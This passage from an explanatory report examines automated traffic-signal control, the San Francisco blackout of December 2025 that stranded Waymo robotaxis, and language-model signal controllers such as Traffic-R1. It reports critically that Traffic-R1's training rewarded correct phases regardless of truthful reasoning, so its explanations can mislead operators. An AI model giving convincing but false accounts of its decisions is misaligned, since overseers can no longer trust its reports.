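The choice of measure also changes how a controller behaves. Alsaqabi trained one version to maximise only the number of cars that got through the junction, with no penalty for queues or waiting. Its delay averaged 76.6 seconds per vehicle across three levels of traffic, compared with 49.1 under fixed-time control.

Minimising vehicle delay avoids that failure, but it treats a full bus and a car with one person as equal. Suppose a bus with 40 people is approaching a green light that is about to end. Extending the green saves the bus 60 seconds but makes 15 cars on the cross street, with 18 people in total, wait 10 seconds longer.

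| Unit | Time saved | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle-seconds | 1 × 60 = 60 | 15 × 10 = 150 |
| Person-seconds | 40 × 60 = 2,400 | 18 × 10 = 180 |

A controller ends the green if it minimises vehicle delay and extends it if it minimises person delay. Minimising person delay does not require an exact passenger count here, because extending the green is better whenever the bus carries more than three people.

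Many cities give buses priority at signals. Metro Magazine's *SamTrans Completes Transit Signal Prioritization Pilot Project* describes a four-month pilot in East Palo Alto, California, in which delays at junctions fell by 45 percent for northbound buses and 19 percent for southbound ones. These figures cover only the left-hand column of the table above. Filling in the other column would require measuring how much longer traffic on the cross streets waited.

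Person delay can be unfair too. If a longer green on the main road saves 100 people 3 seconds each, it saves 300 person-seconds, so by that measure it is worthwhile even if one pedestrian waits an extra 200 seconds. A limit on each person's waiting time would prevent this.

### Side streets and pedestrians

With the automated signals in Florida, queues on the main roads shrank by 16 percent on average, while queues on the side streets grew by 17 percent. About as many cars got through from the side streets as before. Elefteriadou and colleagues estimate that the benefits were 5.4 times the costs, mostly because of shorter journeys along the main roads, before counting any effect on crashes. That may well justify the systems overall, but someone who lives on a side street and rarely drives along the main road gets little of the benefit.

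Sharma and colleagues conclude that the Omaha system left both the main road and the side streets worse off in most periods of normal traffic, although shorter cycles reduced side-street delay at most junctions during rush hours in the second stage. In Pittsburgh, Smith and colleagues drove only the 12 busiest routes and gave busier routes more weight, so delays on quiet approaches could hardly affect their result.

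The measurements often leave out pedestrians. In 2017, Seattle installed SCOOT on Mercer Street, a busy road that leads to a motorway. Pedestrians complained that the walk signal no longer came on automatically. The city replied in the Seattle Department of Transportation's *Adapting to Mercer Street* (2017) that showing the walk signal in every cycle, whether or not anyone was there, would be inefficient and slow down traffic.

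The engineering argument for this is that pedestrians need about 24 seconds to cross 60 feet, whereas three cars on the side street might need fewer than 10. If the signal allows time for pedestrians and nobody crosses, the main road loses about 15 seconds of green.

Engineers also have practical reasons to count vehicles rather than people. A wire loop detects a car but not its passengers, and a push button doesn't show how many people are waiting. Vehicle delay is a standard measure, so engineers can compare results from different cities and check them with ordinary equipment. To measure people's delay, they would have to estimate how many people are in each vehicle, and someone would have to decide whether a minute on foot in the rain should count the same as a minute in a car. On a road with few pedestrians and no buses, this extra work might not change any signal timings.

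The Urbanist, a nonprofit news site in Seattle that has criticised the automated signals on Mercer Street, summarises the city's own before-and-after figures. Eastbound car journeys became 18 seconds faster in the morning and 2.7 minutes faster in the evening, but average westbound journeys became slower. Pedestrians sometimes waited more than three minutes to cross. In another article, The Urbanist (2018) reported that the city did not measure pedestrian delay, so its figures could not show whether the faster car journeys were worth the longer waits.

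In June 2017, Seattle extended the walk signal at six junctions from 7 seconds to either 15 or 40, depending on how much green time SCOOT was already giving traffic. Seattle Department of Transportation (2017) reported no negative effect on travel times along Mercer Street over the next two weeks. That is a short test by the operator, but it suggests that some pedestrians had been held back unnecessarily, during greens that were long enough for them to cross. According to Seattle Department of Transportation's *University District Transportation Technology & Safety Improvements*, the city has since changed its general policy and now gives priority to automatic walk signals with each vehicle phase. It has also tested cameras that detect pedestrians and cyclists without a push button, and Seattle Department of Transportation's *FY17 Seattle MICMA Final Report* describes that test as successful.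 As such cameras spread, more signals will be able to count pedestrians and cyclists as well as cars.

A controller can also learn to reduce both pedestrian and vehicle waiting times. In *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning*, Poudel, Wang and colleagues simulated a 750-metre road through a university campus in Charlotte, North Carolina, with one junction and seven crossings between junctions. At twice the observed traffic, their controller cut the average wait from 6.0 to 2.0 seconds for pedestrians and from 42.6 to 20.5 seconds for vehicles, compared with fixed-time signals.

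The result again depends on the baseline, because the seven crossings have no signals in reality and drivers have to give way. Compared with that arrangement, pedestrians waited about as long and vehicles about 20 percent less in heavier traffic. The reward multiplies the number of people or vehicles waiting by the longest wait among them, then applies a steeply rising penalty. Poudel and colleagues chose the scaling by experiment. Before the steep penalty is applied, waiting vehicles at the main junction count 25 percent more than an equal number of pedestrians who have waited just as long, and a full bus counts as one vehicle.

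## What happens when traffic or power leaves the expected range?

Within minutes, a football match or a closed bridge can change how many cars reach a junction and where they are going. Signals usually keep running, though perhaps badly. A power cut stops the signals, as well as other equipment that might have helped.

### Training on one traffic pattern or several

Kwesiga and colleagues, at Georgia Tech and Southern Methodist University, tested how their trained controller handles unfamiliar traffic at its single imaginary junction. They compared it with actuated control that had detectors on every movement and the same minimum greens and clearance times. They optimised the actuated timings separately for each traffic pattern, which made this baseline harder to beat than the fixed-time plans used for comparison in many such studies.

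The learned controller cut average delay by 11 to 32 percent on a traffic pattern used in training, depending on the movement. The reduction was smallest for traffic going straight along the main street and larger for side-street traffic.

The researchers trained one controller on pattern A alone and another on patterns A, B and C. They then ran both on new patterns and scored how much each new pattern differed from the training patterns, with 0 meaning identical.

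| Test pattern | Difference from A | Difference from the closest of A, B and C | Trained on A only | Trained on A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.216 | 0.205 | Less delay than actuated control on most movements | Less delay on most movements |
| D | 0.603 | 0.349 | More delay than actuated control for eastbound traffic | Less delay on most movements, slightly more on two quiet left turns |

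Varied training clearly helped on pattern D. But D resembles B more than it resembles A, so the second controller also had an easier test. Nobody tested it on a pattern as far from all its training data as D is from A. The paper's conclusion that it consistently beat actuated control is a little too strong, because two left turns did worse. Each carries only 60 vehicles an hour, so they count for little when a controller is trained to reduce total delay.

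Kwesiga and colleagues kept total traffic between half of the junction's capacity and slightly above capacity. They chose this range because far above capacity, most phases run to their maximum green time, so learned and actuated control both behave much like a fixed-time plan. In a mass evacuation, better training might therefore make little difference at a single junction. The simulated detectors never failed.

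### Training for the worst pattern

Ordinary training rewards good average performance, which can hide a serious failure. Suppose one controller leaves 40 cars queuing under each of seven traffic patterns and 120 under an eighth, while another leaves 55 under all eight. The first has the shorter average queue, 50 cars against 55, but its longest queue is more than twice as long as the second's. Distributionally robust training aims to improve the worst case. It tries to raise the smallest *J*ₖ, where *J*ₖ is the expected total reward under pattern *k*, as well as the average.

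Pei and colleagues did this in three stages on their nine-junction grid. They first trained the signals on evenly spread traffic, then froze them and trained a second program to make traffic difficult. Every ten minutes, this program receives the average speed and density at each junction and mixes eight traffic patterns in the proportions it predicts will cause the most waiting. Finally, they froze that program and retrained the signals on the traffic it generated.

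Retraining shortened average queues by 21 to 69 percent, depending on the traffic pattern. The worst pattern before retraining left about 105 vehicles queuing across the grid, compared with about 51 for the worst pattern afterwards, which was a different one. Queues also fell by 42 percent on a ninth pattern, which was based on the city of Sioux Falls and not used in any training.

These gains are large, but the comparison is weak because the original controller had trained on only one pattern. Pei and colleagues did not retrain another copy on an equal mix of the eight patterns, so the results don't show how much the search for difficult traffic helped beyond training on varied traffic. The tests also changed only where cars came from and went, keeping the total at 5,000 vehicles an hour.

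### Recovery after a road loses capacity

A crash or flood reduces the number of cars a road can carry, and drivers change their routes and departure times over the following days. Qiannian Xiang and colleagues trained traffic signals to handle this longer adjustment. HEP Journals' *AI-enabled traffic signals help urban road networks recover faster from disruption* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher, summarises the work.

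The controller receives the flow and capacity of each road and adjusts the green splits. Its reward depends on the accumulated gap between disrupted and normal performance. A network that runs 20 percent worse for ten rounds loses roughly as much as one that runs 40 percent worse for five, so the controller can increase its reward by making the disruption milder or shorter.

The researchers cut the capacity of selected roads by 25, 50 or 75 percent in simulated versions of Sioux Falls and Anaheim. In one severe case in Sioux Falls, traffic settled after 38 rounds of drivers revising their choices, compared with 59 under fixed-time control and 49 under the best conventional method. The accumulated loss was about half that under the best conventional method. A round is a step in the model and does not correspond to a day in a real city.

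The choice of reward explains part of the gain. In another severe case, a controller rewarded only for reducing total travel cost had a loss of 5.55 on the researchers' index, compared with 4.71 for the one rewarded for recovery. None of the three conventional methods was actuated control, which many cities already have. The controller can detect a crash only from its effect on flow and capacity, whereas a language-model agent could in principle read the police report.

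### Clearing the way for an ambulance

An approaching ambulance is a rare event with a planned procedure. Suppose an ambulance is travelling east on the side street of the four-way junction described earlier, while the main street has a green light.

1. A transmitter on the ambulance sends an infrared or radio signal to a receiver at the junction, or the dispatch centre forwards the vehicle's GPS position. The controller registers the approach it is on.
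2. The controller ends the main street's green, with its normal yellow and all-red. Engineers decide in advance whether pedestrians get their full crossing time or a shorter one.
3. All eastbound traffic gets a green, including left turns, because the controller may not have the ambulance's route. The cars in front can then move off. The green ends when the ambulance has passed or a time limit expires, so a faulty transmitter cannot hold the junction indefinitely.
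4. The controller serves the traffic that has been waiting and then works its way back into step with neighbouring signals.

The second step determines how early the ambulance must send its request. Changing the phase takes about 5 seconds, but pedestrians who have just stepped into a 60-foot crossing may need 17 seconds first. An ambulance at 40 miles per hour covers about 400 metres in those 22 seconds. If ten cars are waiting at the red and leave at two-second intervals, they need another 20 seconds, so the request has to arrive when the ambulance is about 750 metres away. On a street with signals every 400 metres, the ambulance will not yet have reached the previous junction.

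A signal can take longer to return to coordination than the interruption lasted. If it is 30 seconds behind its neighbours and the controller shortens each 90-second cycle to 80 seconds, it needs three cycles, or four minutes, to catch up. A second ambulance in that time would start the process again.

Pre-emption saves an ambulance at most the time it would have spent at the red light or in the queue. Suppose that is 30 seconds, and traffic on the main street has to wait 30 seconds longer. At 1,200 vehicles an hour, about ten arrive in that time and wait an average of 15 seconds each, not counting the time the queue takes to clear. That adds at least 150 person-seconds of delay, compared with 90 saved if the ambulance carries three people. A controller that minimised person delay would refuse the request. A minute matters far more to a patient in cardiac arrest than to a commuter, so pre-emption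 has to override that objective.

Signal pre-emption can save seconds at a junction, but response time also includes handling the call, getting the crew on the road and finding the patient. A field trial would need to time whole responses with and without pre-emption, and measure delay on the other streets until the signals were coordinated again. Pre-emption works only if the signal cabinet has power and the vehicles ahead can move.

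### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. AP's *Power restored to most in San Francisco after massive outage* (2025) reports that it began shortly after 1 p.m. and at its peak affected about a third of the city's Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) customers. City agencies trace it to a fire at a PG&E substation, although KQED, a public broadcaster, reported at the time that some outages had started as early as 9 a.m.

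Many traffic signals went dark, since even the flashing red they show after a fault needs electricity. Drivers are then supposed to treat the junction as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and takes turns. Driverless taxis from Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, are designed to do the same, but many stopped and stayed where they were.

The fullest accounts are two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services. Waymo (2026) answered the commission's questions in January. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) followed in February, on behalf of the city's transport, emergency, fire and police departments. Neither source is neutral, because Waymo argued against new rules and the city wanted them.

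| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| From noon | Some traffic signals are out | Waymo |
| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew reaches the substation and has to move a Waymo car to let other units in | SFMTA |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests from cars to remote staff rise far above normal | Waymo |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and is then blocked by a disabled Waymo car, which delays it by 40 minutes | SFMTA |
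| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for a working fire, and a Waymo car blocks one of the units | SFMTA |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its taxi service | Waymo |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of problems with driverless cars | SFMTA |

Waymo told the commission that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. The city's records show problems earlier than that account suggests, including the car at the substation and calls to Waymo's emergency hotline from about 3 p.m.

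Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, including stops for ordinary congestion. In over 96 percent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Some cars stopped more than once, so the county transportation authority, SFCTA, overstated the number of cars when it later described the total as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

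The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven involved Waymo cars blocking public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The city considers these figures an undercount because its staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork.

### Why the cars waited

The cars could recognise dark signals, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a company blog post, reports that they crossed more than 7,000 that Saturday. In some cases, though, a car sends a request to Waymo's remote assistance team to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the answer. Waymo introduced this check as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and says it had worked in smaller outages. This time, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed.

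KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) puts the number of remote operators at 70 for about 3,000 cars nationwide, as of March 2026. So few operators can be enough when cars run into trouble independently. If each of 800 cars has a 1 percent chance of needing help at a given moment, about eight need it at once on average, and more than 20 almost never do. If a blackout raises the chance to 30 percent for every car, about 240 need help at once.

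Even so, the published figures do not fully explain the backlog. Spread evenly from noon to 11 p.m., 7,000 crossings come to about 11 a minute. Seventy people could keep up with that rate even if every crossing needed a six-minute check. The requests may have bunched in the early evening, or fewer people may have been available because the team also serves other cities. Waymo's filing does not include the number of requests or how long staff took to answer them.

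Slow mobile connections are another possible cause. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks. A Waymo spokesperson told The San Francisco Standard that the outage's "impact on local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025, *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*). Waymo's blog post and filing mention only the volume of requests. Network problems probably worsened the delays, but the networks cannot have failed everywhere, because an unusual number of requests got through.

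In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculates about two further causes. Waymo may have lacked a good way to sort and assign requests once they exceeded its capacity, and the cars may have rejected the remote staff's recommendations. He also notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. A first-come, first-served queue would handle that poorly, because an answer can't help a blocked car until the car in front of it moves.

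Smith also questions whether pausing in a live traffic lane should count as a safe fallback. Stopping until someone confirms the way is clear seems sensible for one car on an ordinary day, but when hundreds of cars do it in the same district, they block the roads.

### How one failure spread

Each system that evening had a reasonable fallback, but the fallback usually depended on something else that was failing. With the signals dark, traffic depended on every vehicle taking its turn. The Waymo cars depended on remote staff, who were overloaded and had to reach the cars over mobile networks that were short of power. Waymo's facilities had lost power too, which made it harder to send the cars back to their depots.

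City dispatchers then turned to Waymo's hotline for emergency services. They called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. They were already handling about 40 percent more 911 calls than on an average day. If the hotline did not help, firefighters had to move the car themselves, on a day when calls to the fire department were 58 percent above average. The mayor ended up sending Waymo's chief executive five texts in three hours with the locations of stranded cars, according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*.

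A single substation fire affected the signals, the mobile network and the remote staff. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A reliability estimate based on independent failures makes it seem almost impossible for all three to fail together.

Part of this was foreseeable. SFMTA describes an emergency on 8 June 2025 in which dispatchers called the same hotline five times, for 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response. In that case, too, Waymo acted only after a text from the mayor.

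### Changes in 2026

Waymo told the commission in January that it could now mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context so that they request fewer confirmations. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an internal alert, so staff can respond sooner. Both changes address the overload, but they would help less if mobile networks failed completely, because the blackout marking presumably has to reach the cars over those networks.

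At a city hearing in March, Waymo apologised and said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but could not say how many people it had added. The fire and emergency departments wanted their "avoid the area" alerts to feed directly into Waymo's software, but Waymo's representative would not commit to this. During the power cut, the departments had sent two such alerts about the 5:32 p.m. fire, and 21 minutes after the first, a dispatcher was still on hold about the car in the way. The day before the hearing, according to KQED, a Waymo car had blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas.

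A 2024 California law, AB 1777, gave robotaxi companies until 1 July 2026 to set up a phone line on which emergency services can reach a person within 30 seconds. The city has asked for more, including emergency plans that grow with the fleet and joint exercises to test them. *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (Roy, 2025) reports a similar proposal from the engineers Missy Cummings and Philip Koopman. They would require an additional permit above a certain fleet size, and a company would have to show that it can handle large-scale failures to get one. Waymo argued in January that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission's current rulemaking needed to address.

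Traffic broke down again on 4 July 2026. KQED reports that Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who had called for the March hearing, sent a letter of inquiry about it.

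## Can a language model handle accidents and ambulances at a junction?

In simulations and written tests, language models often choose a sensible response to an accident or an approaching ambulance, but there is very little evidence from real streets. The models can read incident reports, and researchers have connected them to traffic signals in two main ways. Under direct control, the model picks the next signal phase. Under supervisory control, it changes the settings of a conventional controller, which picks the phases.

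### Direct control with Traffic-R1

*Traffic-R1* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model built to control traffic lights directly. Its 3 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, make it small enough to run on a single graphics card. For each decision, software turns the sensor readings into text that lists the number of cars queuing and approaching for each of four phases, two for traffic going straight and two for left turns. The text can also end with a report of an incident. The model writes its reasoning, then names one phase. In simulation, that phase gets 15 seconds of green, 3 of yellow and 2 of all-red, so the model decides every 20 seconds.

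The researchers started from Qwen2.5-3B, a general-purpose model, and trained it in two stages. For the first, they assembled 3,000 traffic situations. A model proposed a phase for each one, a simulator tested the proposal, and two traffic experts from a group of 11 accepted or corrected it. During training, the model answered the same situation several times, and the software compared each answer's reward with the average for those answers. Suppose two of eight answers match the experts' phase and earn 1 point each, while the others earn nothing. The average is 0.25, so the two score +0.75 and become more likely, and the other six score −0.25 and become less likely.

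The second stage is reinforcement learning on a simulated grid of 16 junctions with up to 8,000 vehicles an hour. The reward depends on queues and waiting times over a series of decisions and is split equally among them. Neighbouring junctions can also send each other short messages, for example about an approaching ambulance. The training includes no incident reports, so when one appears later, the model has to rely on its general training on text and its training on routine traffic.

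### The test on 200 incidents

Zou and colleagues condensed records from traffic management departments into 200 short incident descriptions. They counted how often each model chose a phase that matched the traffic managers' response.

| Model | Parameters | Agreement with traffic managers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 0.88 |
| Traffic-R1 | 3 billion | 0.85 |
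| LLMLight, an earlier model trained for signals | 7 billion | 0.42 |
| Random choice | | 0.25 |

A score of 0.85 means 170 matches out of 200. If the descriptions are a random sample of incidents, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 200), or about 0.025, which gives a 95 percent range of roughly 0.80 to 0.90. The gap between Traffic-R1 and Qwen2.5-72B could easily be due to chance, but its gap with DeepSeek-R1 probably isn't. Coming this close to DeepSeek-R1, which is more than 200 times larger, is still a good result for Traffic-R1.

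It is less clear that the managers' response was always right. In one published example, an accident in the eastbound lane causes congestion, and the accepted answer is a green for east-west traffic. In another, vehicles have spun out in the westbound lane, and the accepted answer is a green for north-south traffic. Both can make sense, depending on whether cars can still get past, but the descriptions don't include this. Three of the ten published examples accept two different phases. A random choice would match an accepted answer about a third of the time on those ten examples.

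Traffic-R1 disagreed with the managers in 30 cases, and Zou and colleagues do not report which ones. Each error counts the same in the score, but the wrong signal phase outside a school at closing time might delay drivers by half a minute, while sending cars towards an injured pedestrian could kill someone.

In a simulation of Hangzhou, the researchers made 5 percent of the vehicles, or about 150 in an hour, emergency vehicles. The emergency vehicles' average journey took 216 seconds with Traffic-R1, 223 with DeepSeek-R1 and 288 with max pressure, which treats an ambulance like any other vehicle. Ordinary pre-emption, which needs no language model, might achieve most of the gain over max pressure, but the researchers did not include it in the comparison.

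### Six weeks in a Chinese city

Traffic-R1 has also run on real streets, at 10 junctions in the commercial centre of a large, unnamed Chinese city. About 55,000 vehicles pass through the area each day. For six weeks, the city alternated weekly between Traffic-R1 and manual control by its operators. The researchers measured queues on weekdays from 4 to 7:30 p.m. With Traffic-R1, the average queue fell from 34.5 to 31.3, or 9.3 percent, and the maximum queue from 50.3 to 48.1. Staff time fell from over two hours a day to over half an hour.

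Alternating weeks is better than a before-and-after comparison, because a gradual change in traffic affects both methods. But each method had only about 15 evenings, and Zou and colleagues give no range of uncertainty. Three of the seven authors list the technology company PCITECH as an affiliation, so the measurements are not independent of the supplier. In the abstract of the version published at ACL, a major conference on language technology, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2026) report lower figures, with queues more than 5 percent shorter and half the operator workload.

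The trial also did not test direct control as described above. The researchers write that rules and safety requirements made fully automatic control infeasible. For routine traffic, a separate forecasting program predicted the next day's flows, Traffic-R1 drafted a timing plan from the forecast, and human experts approved the plan before the signals used it. The model made immediate changes only during incidents, under expert supervision. Zou and colleagues do not report how many incidents occurred or how well the model handled them. The shorter queues therefore show that the model can help prepare a good timing plan, but they provide almost no evidence of how well it handles accidents.

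Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce false statements that fit the rest of the text. Zou and colleagues write that they could not analyse in detail how hallucinations might destabilise traffic signals at a large scale, because their deployment was limited in size and the traffic authorities imposed restrictions.

### Routine traffic and newer models

A learned controller often does badly on a road network it has not trained on, and Traffic-R1 is meant to avoid this. In the researchers' own simulations of five traffic patterns from Jinan and Hangzhou, travel times were shorter under Traffic-R1 than under max pressure or any learned controller they tried. None of the controllers had trained on these networks.

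Zou and colleagues also claim that Traffic-R1 beats learned controllers trained on the test networks, but in their own results one such controller, Advanced-CoLight, had shorter travel times on three of the five patterns. Advanced-CoLight's reported travel times with and without training on the test networks also differ by exactly 100, 110, 100, 200 and 200 seconds. Separate simulations would hardly ever produce such round differences, and the researchers do not explain them, so these comparisons deserve little weight until someone does.

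*ProcessLight* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study from Tongji University in Shanghai, later tested the published version of Traffic-R1 on the same five patterns and found travel times only 1 to 4 percent shorter than those of max pressure. Advanced-CoLight was faster than Traffic-R1 on all five, although it had been trained only on an artificial network. But *CoLLMLight* (Yuan, Lai and Liu, 2026) found that Advanced-CoLight's travel times in Jinan and Hangzhou were about 44 and 32 percent longer than those of max pressure. How well a learned controller transfers seems to depend heavily on who trained it and how.

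Zhao and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a general-purpose model from 2026, without extra training on traffic. They instructed it to consider queues, congestion further on and neighbouring junctions before choosing a phase. Travel times were 4 to 6 percent shorter than with max pressure. LLaMA3-8B, a much smaller and older model, did far worse in *OracleTSC* (2026). Without extra training, it produced journeys averaging 595 seconds at one simulated junction, compared with 100 to 120 seconds for learned controllers.

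A current model can thus run signals reasonably well in simulation, at least in routine traffic. But max pressure, a formula that a cheap computer can evaluate instantly, comes within a few percent of its performance. The better argument for a language model is its ability to respond to incidents, but the tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro included none. DeepSeek-R1, which had the highest score on the 200 descriptions, dates from January 2025. Newer models may well do better, but that test has not yet shown this.

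### Supervisory control: one accident, step by step

*Virtual Traffic Police* (Wei, Wang and Yang, 2026) argues against letting a language model pick signal phases, because it responds too slowly, it can hallucinate, and cities would have to replace expensive equipment. The paper's system, developed at the National University of Singapore and tested in simulation, keeps the conventional controller and adjusts the controller's estimate of how many cars each lane can carry.

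Suppose a crash blocks every lane on the western approach to a junction. Thirty cars are stuck behind it, and 12 are waiting on the north-south road. The roads beyond the junction are clear, and all saturation flows start at 1. Max pressure gives the western approach a pressure of 30 and the north-south road a pressure of 12, so it keeps showing a green light to cars that can't move.

1. A description of the accident arrives, with its time, location and type.
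2. The software searches a database of past incidents for similar descriptions. It then searches again for incidents with similar effects on traffic, because a crash and roadworks can both close a lane. Each entry explains what happened to traffic and how to adjust the controller.
3. The language model reads these entries and sets new saturation flows. For the blocked lanes, the right value is 0.
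4. A second pass of the model checks the result. It asks whether capacity changed in the right direction, whether the size of the change suits the incident, and whether only the affected lanes changed.
5. Max pressure recalculates. The western approach now has a pressure of 0 × 30 = 0, so the north-south road gets the green. The limits on green time and the yellow light stay the same.

The past reports matter because a cautious guess can fail. In an example with a closed lane, the model set the saturation flow to 0.5 or 0.7 without reports to consult. At 0.5, the blocked approach above would still have a pressure of 15, enough to get the green light.

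The check in step 4 cannot stop a bad setting the first time, because in the published algorithm the controller uses the new settings whatever the verdict. The verdict goes into the database to improve the next response. The same language model also both produces and checks the settings, so it may repeat its own mistake in the check.

### Results in four simulated cases

Wei and colleagues tested the system at one junction in SUMO, with DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o as the language models. The database held three reports of crashes and three of roadworks, but none about ambulances or slow pedestrians. These are the results for max pressure in heavy traffic with DeepSeek-V3:

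| Case | Measure | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash that blocks an approach | Average delay per vehicle | 305.5 seconds | 232.3 seconds |
| Roadworks that close some lanes | Average delay per vehicle | 140.2 seconds | 134.7 seconds |
| Ambulance | Average delay per ambulance | 97.6 seconds | 5.2 seconds the first time, 0 the second |
| Elderly pedestrian | Share who finish crossing on green | 29.7% | 84.5% the first time, 98.7% the second |

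The improvement is large in three of the four cases. However, the first attempt was less reliable, and it matters most in an unforeseen incident because the system cannot try again once the ambulance has passed. With GPT-4o, the ambulance delay fell only to 71 seconds on the first attempt and to 6.3 seconds on the second.

A better conventional controller could achieve some of the same gains. In the same crash, predictive control without a language model had an average delay of 215.9 seconds, less than max pressure with one. Adding the model to predictive control reduced the delay further, to 185.3 seconds. For ambulances, the comparison again leaves out ordinary pre-emption.

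The pedestrian case shows that supervisory control can also do harm. When DeepSeek-V3 received only a short prompt, without step-by-step instructions or past reports, the share of elderly pedestrians who finished crossing fell from 29.7 to 4.1 percent. The controller's minimum green time did not prevent this, because Wei and colleagues had calculated it for a walking speed of 1.3 metres per second, and the elderly pedestrians walked at 0.7. A longer minimum green time would protect them without a language model. Transport for NSW, for example, assumes a slower walking speed near retirement homes.

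### How fast must the answer come?

Traffic-R1 took less than 2 seconds per answer on average in the Chinese deployment. That is fast enough to choose a phase every 20 seconds, but too slow for actuated control, which must react to each car. In 2 seconds, an ambulance at 40 miles per hour covers about 36 metres, a small part of the 750 metres of warning it may need on a busy street. The slowest answers are more of a concern than the average, so a direct system needs a fallback for when no answer arrives.

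Yuan and colleagues reduce the wait by having their model analyse traffic at several junctions in the background and store its advice. A shorter step then combines that advice with the latest readings to pick a phase. Supervisory control is even less sensitive to delay because the conventional controller keeps running on its old settings until new ones arrive.

In a third approach, used in *EvoSignal* (2026), the language model writes a control program in advance, and the junction runs only the finished code. Engineers can inspect and test the program before installing it. But it can respond only to the kinds of information it was written to handle, so it could not use an unexpected police report.

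### When the report is wrong

Both designs depend on an accurate description. Wei and colleagues assume that one is available, either from software that interprets camera images or from drivers who report incidents through a navigation app such as Amap. They did not test what happens when the description is false.

Suppose the report of the crash above gives the location as the northern approach instead of the western one. The model sets the northern lanes' capacity to 0, so the cars waiting there no longer count. The 30 stuck cars on the western approach still count in full, so that approach keeps getting the green light. The junction then works worse than it would have without a language model.

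The mistake can also last, because under supervisory control the wrong settings stay in place until the next update. Under direct control, a wrong phase lasts 20 seconds, but the model may choose it again for as long as the false report stays in its input. Engineers could give every report an expiry time and check the report against detector data. If cars keep leaving a lane reported as blocked, the report is probably wrong or out of date.

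Such tests are rare in the field. Sabir, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems*, reviewed 42 groups of studies on language models and related systems in transport. None fully tested how a system handles missing, uncertain or conflicting information, and none provided substantial evidence about robustness and failures. The review's signal-control studies do not include Traffic-R1, whose trial would not fill either gap. Sabir and colleagues conclude that verified controllers and accountable operators should remain responsible for safe timings, fallbacks and final decisions, which favours supervisory control.

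### Convincing explanations

Traffic-R1 writes out its reasoning before it names a phase, which could help an operator spot a mistake. But Zou and colleagues rewarded the model for choosing the right phase in the right format and for reducing queues, so a false explanation that led to a good phase received the same reward as a true one.

In one of the paper's own examples, students are waiting to cross from north to south, and the model chooses the phase for vehicles going straight north and south. Its explanation calls this phase a "pedestrian crossing". The choice may be right, since pedestrians often cross alongside parallel traffic, but an operator who relied on the explanation might believe that the cars had a red light.

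Zhao and colleagues took the reasoning for 100 traffic situations and added errors by reversing true statements or replacing the chosen phase with a worse one. Training based only on the final result would have pushed 22 percent of the reasoning steps in the wrong direction, reinforcing some false steps because the chosen phase was good and discouraging some true ones because it was bad.

Their remedy is to break the reasoning into claims that software can check, such as "the east-west queue is longer than the north-south queue", and to penalize claims that contradict the sensor data. This makes the explanation more trustworthy where there is data to compare it with, but it doesn't help with a false accident report if no sensor covers the lane reported as blocked.

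### Could it replace a police officer?

When an accident overwhelms a junction, the usual response is to send a police officer to take over the signals. Wei and colleagues call this slow and labour-intensive, but they give no costs. They compared the language model with unadjusted signals and did not simulate an officer.

In the crash simulation, the model saved about 73 seconds per vehicle. That would be a saving of about 130 hours of waiting if it applied to all of the roughly 6,400 vehicles due in the hour. But an officer who arrived after 20 minutes might direct traffic just as well from then on, so the model's contribution could be closer to a third of that total.

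The officer can also see whether the report is accurate, wave cars around the wreck and stop traffic for an injured person. Many crashes need police anyway, so a city would save less than the full cost of sending an officer. A language model may be most useful in the minutes before an officer arrives, or at minor incidents that no officer would attend.

The Chinese trial saved around an hour and a half of staff time a day across 10 junctions, but experts still had to approve plans and supervise incidents. A city also has to keep enough people on call for its worst hours, such as during San Francisco's power cut.

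## How do automated systems decide who uses electricity and when?

The electricity grid stores almost nothing, so power stations and batteries have to supply as much as customers use at every moment. A utility that expects a shortage can start an expensive reserve power station or, in the worst case, cut off whole districts. It can also use demand response, which means getting some customers to use less for a few hours. In homes, a company's server increasingly does this by sending a command to a thermostat, car charger or battery. The British government wants 10 to 12 gigawatts of such flexibility from households and businesses by 2030, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's policy decision *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2026).

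### One event, from forecast to payment

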